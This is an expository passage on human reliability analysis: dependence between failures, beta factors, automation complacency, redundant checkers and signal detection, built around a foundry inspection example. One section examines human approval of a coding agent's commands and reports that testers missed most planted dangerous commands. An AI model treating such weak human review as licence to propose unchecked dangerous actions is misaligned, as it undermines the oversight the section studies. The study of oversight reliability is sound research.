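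They also warn against counting the same cause twice. If the analyst has already raised both error probabilities because the crew is under stress, stress is not a reason to add dependence as well.

### Calculating dependence from its causes

The NRC has since developed a method that asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, begin with five possible links between two failures:

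- they involve the same function or system;
- they happen close together in time;
- the same people do both tasks;
- the tasks are in the same place;
- both tasks use the same procedure.

If no source of dependence applies, the analyst treats the failures as independent. If a faulty procedure probably caused the first failure, the second task uses the same procedure, and nobody has a chance to correct it in between, the second failure is certain. A relevant success between the two failures breaks the dependence.

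In the remaining cases, the analyst can do a quick calculation or a detailed one. The quick version gives each effect of the first failure a value d for its impact, and combines these with the second task's own error probability:

P(second failure, given the first) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) gives values of d from 0.001 to 0.35. Suppose p is 0.001, the first failure has given the crew a slightly wrong idea of the situation (d = 0.05), and the crew has two to three times as long as it needs for the second task (d = 0.01). The probability of the second failure is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.06. If the crew had at least four times as long as it needed, the time effect would disappear and the probability would be 0.051.

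That 0.051 is the same as THERP's value for low dependence. With only one effect, the new formula simplifies to d + (1 − d) × p, which is THERP's weighted average with d as the weight. The main improvement is that each d refers to a specific cause, so plant staff can see what to change. The numbers still come from the NRC's method for estimating single error probabilities, not from counts of joint failures. The NRC published the method as research information, not regulatory guidance.

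The detailed version drops the d values. The analyst works out how the first failure has changed the second task, for example by leaving less time or adding new steps, and re-estimates that task's error probability from scratch.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, model the causes of dependence in a network of probabilities. They separate two ways in which a first failure can raise the probability of a second. The first failure can make the conditions worse, for example by adding stress, or it can be evidence that the conditions were already bad, without changing them.

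In an invented example of the second case, a procedure has a 5% chance of being confusing. People make an error in 10% of tasks with a confusing procedure and 0.1% with a clear one, which averages 0.6%. Once someone has made an error, the chance that the procedure is confusing rises from 5% to 84%, and the probability of an error in the next task that uses it rises from 0.6% to 8.4%. A confusing procedure has the same effect here as a faint crack in the foundry example. A success makes a confusing procedure less likely and slightly lowers the next error probability. The analyst needs an error probability for each condition, however, and good data on these are scarce.

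### Lower limits on joint error

Even with these corrections, a long enough sequence of human errors can have a tiny calculated probability. For five errors that each have a probability of 0.001 on their own, with low dependence between each pair, the combined probability is about 7 in a billion. Many analysts therefore do not accept a calculated probability below a fixed limit.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces these bounds to NRC guidance, which suggested that the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be below about 1 in 100,000 without a justification. The limit was meant to allow for shared causes that analysts usually leave out, such as an operator having a heart attack. Later documents sometimes relaxed it to 1 in a million. According to Presley and colleagues, neither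 figure has a particular technical basis, and many analysts came to treat the limit as absolute when it may have been intended as a prompt to check their work.

Analysts have good reason to distrust very low failure estimates. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 failures that were individually minor. Many of these failures came from poor maintenance, poor procedures or known problems that nobody had fixed. Such conditions can affect several tasks at once, and risk models mostly leave them out.

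But a fixed limit can also distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences each get the minimum of 1 in 100,000, and the only reason for the limit is that an operator might have a heart attack. The same heart attack would cause both sets of errors, so the chance that either happens is still 1 in 100,000, but the model adds the two and gets 2 in 100,000. With hundreds of sequences, the error could be large. The limit also gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances to recover and one with five, so the results don't show the benefit of the extra chances.

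Presley and colleagues propose calculating the risk first without a limit and then with one. If both results lead to the same decision, the analyst can stop. If they don't, the analyst should examine the sequences responsible for the difference and describe how the crew would deal with them. This seems better than building the limit into the model, because it shows when a decision depends on a number nobody can justify.

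### The beta factor for equipment

Analysts make a similar correction for duplicate equipment. In the simplest version, β (beta) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would give only 0.0001.

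More than 90% of the joint failures in this example have a shared cause. A third identical component would lower the probability that everything fails only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, if the shared causes disabled all three. Halving β would lower it to 0.0006 with two components. The plant would therefore do better to reduce the shared causes than to add another identical component.

β has nearly the same role as the weight in THERP, since the chance that the second component fails after the first is slightly more than β. Whaley and Kelly note that risk models use this factor, or more detailed versions of it, for shared causes such as common maintenance or design that the model does not include separately.

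### Credit for an operator who answers an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and lists the safeguards that could stop it from becoming an accident, leaving out any that are not independent. The analyst then multiplies the estimated frequency by the probability that each remaining safeguard fails.

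Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years. An operator should respond to a high-level alarm, and an automatic valve should shut off the flow if the operator doesn't. The valve fails in 1% of cases. By a common convention, the analyst assumes the operator fails at least 10% of the time, however good the training. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

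The operator gets even this limited credit only if there is a clear alarm, a known response and enough time to carry it out. The alarm must also be independent of the original failure. If it uses the same level sensor as the failed control, and that sensor caused the failure, the alarm may never sound. The operator then gets no credit, and the estimate rises to once in 1,000 years.

This method gives a safeguard either full credit or none, which makes the arithmetic easy but gives the analyst no way to represent two safeguards that are partly dependent. The 10% limit partly makes up for this by leaving room for some dependence that the analyst has missed.

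The 10% covers every step of the operator's response, from noticing the alarm to completing the right action, but it can still be too low. The foundry's supervisor, who watches the camera's pictures on a screen, fails to stop about half of the cracked castings that the camera misses. Assuming 10% for her would underestimate the number of cracked castings that escape by a factor of about five.

### From two human errors to a machine and a person

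Swain and Guttmann built the five levels of dependence for successive human actions, and nearly all of their examples concern people. They also mention dependence between events in the system and people's reactions to them, but applying the levels to a machine failure followed by a human failure extends their method.

The formulas are fairly easy to apply. In the foundry, the camera misses 100 of 1,000 cracked castings, and the inspector's miss rate, p, is 20%.

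| Level of dependence | Inspector's miss rate on the camera's misses | Castings that both miss | Parallel reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 20 | 98.0% |
| Low | 24% | 24 | 97.6% |
| Moderate | 31% | 31 | 96.9% |
| High | 60% | 60 | 94.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 100 | 90.0% |

Low dependence makes little difference here because the inspector's miss rate is already high. When some cracks are easy to find and others hard, as in the previous section, both partners miss 50 castings, which is between the counts for moderate and high dependence.

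The correction can give an impossible result, depending on which failure the analyst starts with. Suppose the analyst starts with the inspector, who misses 200 castings, and assumes high dependence for the camera. The camera's miss rate then rises from 10% to 55%, which implies that both miss the same 110 castings, even though the camera misses only 100 in total.

Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that THERP's equations can break the laws of probability in this way when the two failure rates differ. One defence of THERP is that p is the error rate for an action on its own, and an earlier error could raise the overall rate above p. This can happen with people, but not with the inspector and the camera, because the inspector's mistakes do not make the camera miss more cracks.

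Herberger and Boring suggest measuring dependence on a scale from independence up to the highest value that the two failure rates allow, with high dependence at the midpoint. If the inspector misses a casting, the camera's chance of missing it too is 10% with independence and at most 100/200, or 50%. The midpoint is 30%, so both miss 30% of the inspector's 200 misses, or 60 castings. Starting with the camera's misses also gives 60. The scale also extends below independence, so it can represent an inspector who is especially good at finding the cracks that the camera misses.

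This corrects the calculation, but the foundry still has to choose a level of dependence. The handbook's criteria are of little use for that, because how closely a camera and an inspector work in time and place doesn't determine whether they miss the same cracks. The failure rates here are high enough that the foundry can instead measure directly how often both miss the same crack, as the handbook would advise.

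## How working with a machine changes the person's reliability

If the foundry measures how often the camera and the inspector miss the same crack, the result holds only while both keep working as they did during the measurement. If the foundry then buys a better camera, the inspector will find fewer cracks that the camera missed, so she may begin to look less closely and miss a larger share of cracks herself.

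Psychologists have several names for changes of this kind. Complacency means checking a machine less when it is usually right. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own search or judgement. Social loafing, observed mainly in groups of people, means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone.

### When a better machine makes the pair worse

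Let u be the machine's failure rate, which earlier formulas called q_M, and let m(u) be the person's miss rate on the cases that the machine gets wrong. (This m belongs to the person, unlike the m(x) in the formula for hard cases.) If either partner can stop a fault, then

P(both fail) = u × m(u)

The foundry's current camera misses 10% of cracked castings. If the inspector misses 20% of those, 2.0% of cracked castings reach customers. A new camera misses only 5%, and the table shows what happens depending on how the inspector responds.

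| Camera misses | Inspector misses, of those | Both miss | Escapes per 10,000 cracked castings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 200 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 200 |
| 5% | 45% | 2.25% | 225 |
| 2% | 100% | 2.0% | 200 |

If her miss rate rises to 45%, the foundry lets through more cracks than before, even though its camera now misses half as many. In general, a better machine makes the pair worse when m rises by a larger factor than u falls. Here u halves, so the pair breaks even if m doubles to 40%.

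Since m cannot exceed 100%, a camera that misses fewer than 2% of cracks beats the old arrangement even if the inspector stops looking altogether. The upgrade can therefore backfire only if the new camera misses between 2% and 10%. The risk is also small when the person was already missing most of the machine's failures. If m starts at 80%, it can rise by a factor of 1.25 at most, so halving u is certain to help. The risk is greatest when the inspector is careful and the camera improves only slightly. If u falls from 10% to 8%, the team does worse than before once m exceeds 25%.

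A pair that misses 2.25% is still much better than the inspector alone, who misses 20%. As long as the foundry scraps everything the camera rejects, the pair can't miss more than the camera does.

A better camera can raise m without the inspector becoming careless, because the cracks it leaves her may be harder to find. In the earlier example with easy and hard cracks, 80 of the camera's 100 misses were hard cracks, and she missed 50 of the 100. Suppose a new camera catches all the easy cracks and misses only 40 of the same hard ones. She still misses 60% of hard cracks, so m rises from 50% to 60%, but the number of cracks that both miss falls from 50 to 24. Harder leftovers cannot make the pair worse if the new camera misses only castings that the old one also missed. Testing whether people look less carefully when they work with a machine requires comparing how often they miss the same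 faults with and without it.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

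After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, this difference disappeared and people caught the failures very efficiently.

These results support part of the u × m(u) model. They show that m depends on a person's experience with the machine, but the main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, not between good and bad machines. They also show that m depends on the person's other tasks. An inspector who only inspects may stay careful with a camera that would make her careless if she also had to pack the castings.

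Job experience does not seem to be enough to prevent complacency. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Relying on a machine's prompts

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people miss events more often when a machine usually points them out. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on target while they watched a map and several gauges. Over the eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

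On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Using the unaided rate in the parallel formula would have underestimated the misses on those events by a factor of nearly 14.

Skitka calls these omission errors. The students with the aid also made commission errors. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the screen. The section on breast screening describes a similar bias towards AI ratings among radiologists, and the next section covers the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

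Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid was right. The averages imply that they gave about two fewer where it was silent and four fewer where its instructions were wrong. If the gain and loss per event had stayed the same, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about 20% of events, instead of 12%. But students might have trusted such a poor aid less, which would have changed both the gain and the loss.

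The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated 81% on average, so overconfidence in it doesn't easily explain the errors they made while relying on it. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events, with a correlation of 0.44. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes may therefore achieve little if they still regard the checking as the machine's job.

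### Looking without seeing

In a Berlin experiment closer to the foundry case, reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and two colleagues asked students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students moved a small square with the mouse to bring one part at a time into focus, so the researchers could record how much of each board they had examined. Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found.

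The experimenters simulated the robot's inspection so they could control its mistakes. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment. In the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark. After excluding two people, the study compared 42 students on those five defects. Those who worked alone found an average of 4.23 and missed 15%, while those who worked after the robot found 3.30 and missed 34%.

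The evidence for this difference is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, because the test statistic of −1.83 would give about 0.07 on a two-sided test. The experimenters had at least predicted the direction in advance. With five defects per person, a difference of one defect also depends heavily on which five they chose.

The groups did not differ reliably in the area they examined or the time they spent. Both uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. They also rated their own effort similarly. The study suggests that students working after the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. It cites a similar finding about airline pilots, most of whom looked at a display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If this explanation is right, the foundry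 couldn't detect a loss of attention by timing the inspector or checking that she picks up every casting.

An earlier robot study, by Onnasch and Panayotidis in 2020, found no such loss. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls as fast and as accurately with a robot partner as alone, although they tended to report less effort. The task may explain the difference, because less effort at filling bags visibly reduces the number filled, whereas a person can search with less attention and still make the same clicks in the same time.

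The robot would still be worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students missed 34% of the other five, or about 1.7. If they kept all of its correct marks, the pair missed about 2% of the defects. Because of the students' loss of attention, that was twice the share that the parallel rule would predict, but students working alone missed about 20% over the whole experiment.

### Two people watching the same machine

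Plant managers can add a second operator in case the first is inattentive, but each operator can then rely on the other as well as on the machine.

Skitka tested this with the same flight simulator, comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the gauges and worked through multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. If each member of a pair had been as careful as someone working alone, and the two had noticed events independently, the pair would have missed an average of about 0.6. The multiplication problems may explain part of the shortfall, since they often kept the second student busy.

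Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, directly measured how people check automatic diagnoses. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Among other tasks, they had to verify 144 diagnoses by opening the raw data behind them. Some did this alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that the experimenters would judge only the pair's joint result.

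| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| Either member of a pair | 125 | 87% |

Pairs covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 for a person alone. They would have covered about 137 if both members had checked independently and as much as a person alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not raise reliability, but the study is too small to support that conclusion. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked on average, compared with 32 for a single person, and a difference this large could easily matter in a real plant. However, the pairs' lead was clear in the first eight minutes and then mostly disappeared, because people working alone checked more as time went on while members of pairs checked slightly less.

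The automation in that study never failed, so the study measured how often people checked it but not how many failures they missed. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both in two experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team checked less and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

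The order of the checks can also matter. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone. Each good result from the first checker made another check seem less useful, as the camera's good results would for the inspector.

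### Whether more checkers can do harm

Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because guards may take less care when they know others are on duty. In his numerical example, which Cymek and colleagues describe, each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but in larger crews the loss of effort outweighs the benefit of having more people.

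The foundry's figures show the same pattern. Suppose each inspector catches 80% of cracks when working alone, and each colleague who joins lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points. Their misses are otherwise independent.

| Inspectors | Each catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 67.2% |

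The third inspector adds nothing, and five inspectors do worse than one. But this result depends strongly on how the loss grows. If each new colleague instead lowers every inspector's detection rate by 15% of its current value, the individual rates are 80%, 68%, 58% and so on. The team's reliability then peaks at about 93% with four or five inspectors, and doesn't fall below 80% until there are 13. Few plants would put 13 people on one check, so a team would almost always do better than one inspector, though its advantage shrinks after the fifth.

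Sagan's argument therefore proves that redundancy can backfire, not that it usually does. The experiments above tested only pairs, so they don't show which version of the loss is closer to the truth in larger teams, but they suggest that the loss in pairs can be bigger than 15%. How much a given loss matters also depends on how good people are alone. Someone who already finds nearly everything leaves little for a partner to add, so even a moderate loss of effort can cancel the benefit. If two inspectors who would each catch 80% alone both lose a quarter of their detection rate, each catches 60% and the pair catches 84%, a small gain. If each would catch 90% alone, the same loss leaves the pair catching 89%, slightly less than one person working alone. With a loss of a quarter, the pair and the lone inspector do equally well when each person would catch about 89% alone.

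This kind of failure is less likely with one person and one machine, because the camera's detection rate does not fall when a person is also inspecting. Only the inspector's rate can fall, so the pair still catches at least the camera's 90%. But the people who build the machine can become less careful. Boeing accepted less strict requirements for MCAS because it expected pilots to deal with a failure.

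### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software now requires people to do a similar checking job many times a day. A coding agent is an AI program that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In its more cautious settings, it needs the user's permission before running a command. A dangerous command then does damage only if the agent proposes it and the user approves it, so the agent and the user are in parallel.

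Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so the high approval rate does not by itself show complacency or measure how often users miss a harmful command.

Suppose users approve 97% of 10,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. The 300 requests they reject might include all 10 dangerous ones, for a miss rate of 0%, or none of them, for a miss rate of 100%. The approval rate would prove that users missed something only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous. If 500 were dangerous, for example, users who rejected 300 requests must have approved at least 200 of the 500, or 40%.

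Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and did not tell them which behaviour the study was measuring. Of these, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, so the miss rate was 86.4%. It was about 83% early in a session and about 95% after at least 50 requests.

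These figures have two weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than users at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. But even if users at work missed dangerous commands half as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than two in five of them.

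Users approve some requests more readily than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Someone can reject a safe plan because they want something else, so this figure is not a detection rate. But it suggests that people give more thought to an occasional question about what they want than to a long series of technical requests.

At a miss rate of 86.4%, human review stops few of the agent's dangerous commands, so it can't get much worse. An agent that proposed dangerous commands 14% less often would be safer overall even if users then approved every request without reading it. The u × m(u) problem is more serious for teams whose reviewers still catch most mistakes.

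### Working without the machine again

In all of these studies, people worked with the machine or a partner present. Long use of a machine might also change how well people work without it. This matters for a human backup, who must do the whole task alone after taking over.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen appear to raise this rate while they are on. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients examined with AI and 46.6% of those examined without it. The gain was clear among doctors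 who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among the less experienced.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres did them, some in the three months before their centre introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

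Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so the 22.4% is not a reliability in the sense of R_H. But if adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors' chance of detecting them fell by about 21%. A doctor who had detected adenomas in 80% of the patients who had them would then detect them in only 63%.

The doctors may have lost some of their skill, or become less attentive without the AI's marks. The mix of patients may also have changed. If doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, fewer of the unassisted patients would have had them. The study was not randomised, and the review also names season and other changes over time as possible explanations. These explanations should be taken seriously because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection ability.

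Even if the loss is real, the benefit may outweigh it. Suppose that AI raises detection by 27% in one hospital, as in the Danish trial, and that doctors accustomed to it detect 21% less without it, as in the Polish study. The hospital would then find more adenomas overall than if it had never adopted the AI, as long as it used the AI in more than about 44% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the two studies had different patients and doctors. A net loss is more likely in a hospital with AI in only one of its five examination rooms than in one with AI in all of them.

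### What can restore the person's attention

Getting the inspector to look properly again can reduce escapes as much as a better camera. With a camera that misses 5%, lowering her miss rate from 45% to 20% would cut escapes from 225 to 100 per 10,000 cracked castings. If she still missed 45%, the foundry would need a camera that missed only 2.2% to get the same result.

**Individual feedback** has the clearest experimental support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, some of the people who shared the monitoring expected to be told afterwards how well they had each done. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person. The partner and the task were the same for those who expected no individual feedback, so their poorer performance probably came from motivation rather than from having a partner. A foundry that reports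 only how many cracks escape from the whole line evaluates its inspectors in the way that led to the worst performance in these experiments.

**Training and instructions.** Skitka's experiment with pairs and individuals also tested three versions of the training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. No version reduced the number of silent events that students missed, probably because an instruction can remind a student to check it, while a silent aid gives no reminder. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means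 "eliminate".

If the inspector records her verdict before seeing the camera's, the camera's wrong answers can't sway her, but she still knows that something else is checking the castings. The partners in the 2016 chemical plant experiment couldn't see each other's checks, and they still did fewer checks. The foundry should therefore combine this rule with individual feedback. The rule also prevents the inspector from saving time on castings that the camera has already judged.

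**Planted faults.** To give the inspector feedback, the foundry must know what she missed, but in normal production it often finds out only when a customer complains. It can instead add castings with known cracks to those the camera has passed, and remove any she misses before they leave the building. Anthropic's dangerous commands were planted faults of this kind, but they measured the testers' attention and did not test a way to improve it. The evidence that planted faults keep people alert is indirect. People in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues stayed better at catching failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, which suggests that regular reminders of its limits help.

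A few planted castings are enough to give feedback but not to judge a new camera. If the inspector misses 45% of 50 planted cracks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the foundry could not tell whether her true miss rate was above or below the break-even of 40%. With 400 planted cracks, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. The planted cracks would also need to be as hard to spot as the ones the new camera misses.

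## Misses, false alarms and who decides when the two disagree

So far, the foundry has measured the camera and the inspector almost entirely on cracked castings. But most castings are sound, and both sometimes reject those too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the camera wrongly flags 5% of sound castings and the inspector, working alone, wrongly flags 10%. Each then has a miss rate for cracked castings and a false alarm rate for sound ones. A rule for combining their decisions that lowers one of these rates for the pair usually raises the other.

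### One flag or two

By the two formulas above, the pair misses 2% of cracked castings if the foundry scraps whatever either partner flags, and 28% if it scraps only what both flag. The first rule causes more false alarms, because a sound casting survives only if both partners pass it. The foundry therefore scraps 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of sound castings under the first rule, compared with 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% under the second. All four figures assume that the partners err independently.

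To turn these rates into numbers of castings, the foundry needs the base rate, the share of castings that are cracked. Suppose it is 1%, so 10,000 castings include 100 cracked ones.

| The foundry scraps a casting if | Cracked castings missed, out of 100 | Sound castings scrapped, out of 9,900 | Share of scrapped castings that are cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| the camera flags it | 10 | 495 | 15% |
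| the inspector flags it | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| either flags it | 2 | 1,435 | 6% |
| both flag it | 28 | 50 | 59% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The "both" rule is right on 99.2% of castings and the "either" rule on only 85.6%, but the "both" rule lets through 14 times as many cracks. A foundry that scrapped nothing would be right on 99.0%.

The two rules differ only on the castings where the partners disagree. The camera alone flags 463 castings, 18 of them cracked, and the inspector alone flags 948, of which 8 are cracked. Scrapping the first group costs about 25 sound castings for each crack caught, and scrapping the second costs about 118. The best rule therefore depends on how much harm an escaped crack does:

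- if it costs less than 25 sound castings, scrap only what both flag;
- if it costs between 25 and 118, let the camera's verdict decide;
- if it costs more than 118, scrap what either flags.

With these figures, the inspector should never settle every disagreement, because the camera makes fewer errors of both kinds. The limits also depend on the base rate, and would fall from 25 and 118 to about 2 and 11 if 10% of castings were cracked.

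False alarms can coincide just as misses can, for example when a scratch looks like a crack to both the inspector and the camera. If the inspector flagged every sound casting that the camera flagged, the "either" rule would scrap 10% of sound castings instead of 14.5%, and the "both" rule would scrap 5% instead of 0.5%.

### Rare faults make most alarms false

The camera wrongly flags only 5% of sound castings, but 85% of its flags are false because there are 99 sound castings for every cracked one. If only one casting in 1,000 were cracked, 98% of the flags would be false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, it is common for only a small share of warnings to be true. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of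 the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

An inspector who confirms the camera's flags will therefore spend most of her time on sound castings. The camera is still useful because it leaves her 585 castings to check instead of 10,000, and those include 90 of the 100 cracked ones.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An inspector can miss fewer cracks without getting better at seeing them if she rejects every casting she has doubts about, but she will also scrap more sound ones. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell cracked castings from sound ones from her readiness to reject. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that it works equally well for a person, a machine or the two together. The foundry can therefore compare all three on one scale.

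The theory assumes that each casting gives the observer some amount of evidence for a crack. Cracked castings give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound castings look worse than some cracked ones. In the basic version, the evidence follows a bell curve for each group, and both curves have the same spread. The observer flags every casting whose evidence is above a threshold.

Sensitivity, d, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d = 0 the observer is guessing, and at d = 5 errors are very rare. It can be calculated from the two error rates:

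d = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the camera, d_M = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.28 + 1.65 = 2.93. For the inspector, d_H = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other, while d stays the same. If the foundry let the camera flag 10% of sound castings, the camera would miss 5% of cracked ones, but lowering that limit to 2% would raise the misses to 19%.

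### The best that two partners can do

A verdict leaves out how strong the evidence was. Suppose that the camera and the inspector could instead each report the strength of their evidence, and the foundry could add the two. If it gives them weights a_H and a_M, the averages for cracked and sound castings are a_H × d_H + a_M × d_M apart. With independent evidence, the standard deviation of the sum is √(a_H² + a_M²). The ratio of the two is the pair's sensitivity, and it is greatest when each partner's weight is proportional to its own sensitivity. Then

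d_pair = √(d_H² + d_M²)

For the foundry, the combined sensitivity is √(2.12² + 2.93²) = 3.62, compared with 2.93 for the camera alone. At 3.62, the pair could miss 2% of cracked castings while scrapping 5.9% of sound ones. The "either" rule also misses 2% but scraps 14.5% of sound castings. The exact weights matter little, as equal weights would give a sensitivity of 3.57.

The gain shrinks if the same castings look suspicious to both partners. Let ρ be the correlation between the strengths of their evidence among castings of the same kind, cracked or sound. (This is not the correlation between misses from the section on hard cases, which uses only verdicts.) The best sensitivity becomes

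d_pair = √((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ × d_H × d_M) / (1 − ρ²))

| Correlation of evidence, ρ | Best sensitivity of the pair | Cracked castings missed, if 5% of sound ones are scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.20 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.4% |
| 0.73 | 2.93 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.73, which is d_H/d_M, the inspector's evidence adds nothing to the camera's.

Most machines that work with people give only a verdict. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analysed how much such a verdict can help. Their approximation for independent evidence subtracts 0.3 × d_H × d_M under the square root, which gives 3.35 for the foundry if the camera's threshold is best for the pair. They conclude that such an aid often has limited value for people who already do the task well, and that correlated information reduces that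 value further.

### An alarm followed by a human monitor

In cockpits and control rooms, an alarm often goes off first, and the operator then checks whether it is right. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors with noisy, partly correlated information. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to get the best balance between the alarm's own misses and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors, which in turn depends on the operator's workload.

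The foundry can run into this problem if its inspector is short of time. Suppose she examines only flagged castings and has time for 300 out of every 10,000 produced, and the foundry ships any flagged castings she doesn't reach. The camera flags 585, so she reaches about half of them and confirms 37 cracks. If the foundry raises the camera's threshold until it flags only 2% of sound castings, the camera misses 19% of cracks instead of 10%, but it flags only 279 castings. She can examine them all, and she confirms 65 cracks. If she had time for every flag, the original threshold would be better, because she would confirm 72 cracks.

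False alarms can also change how people respond. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well while it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and misses reduce reliance.

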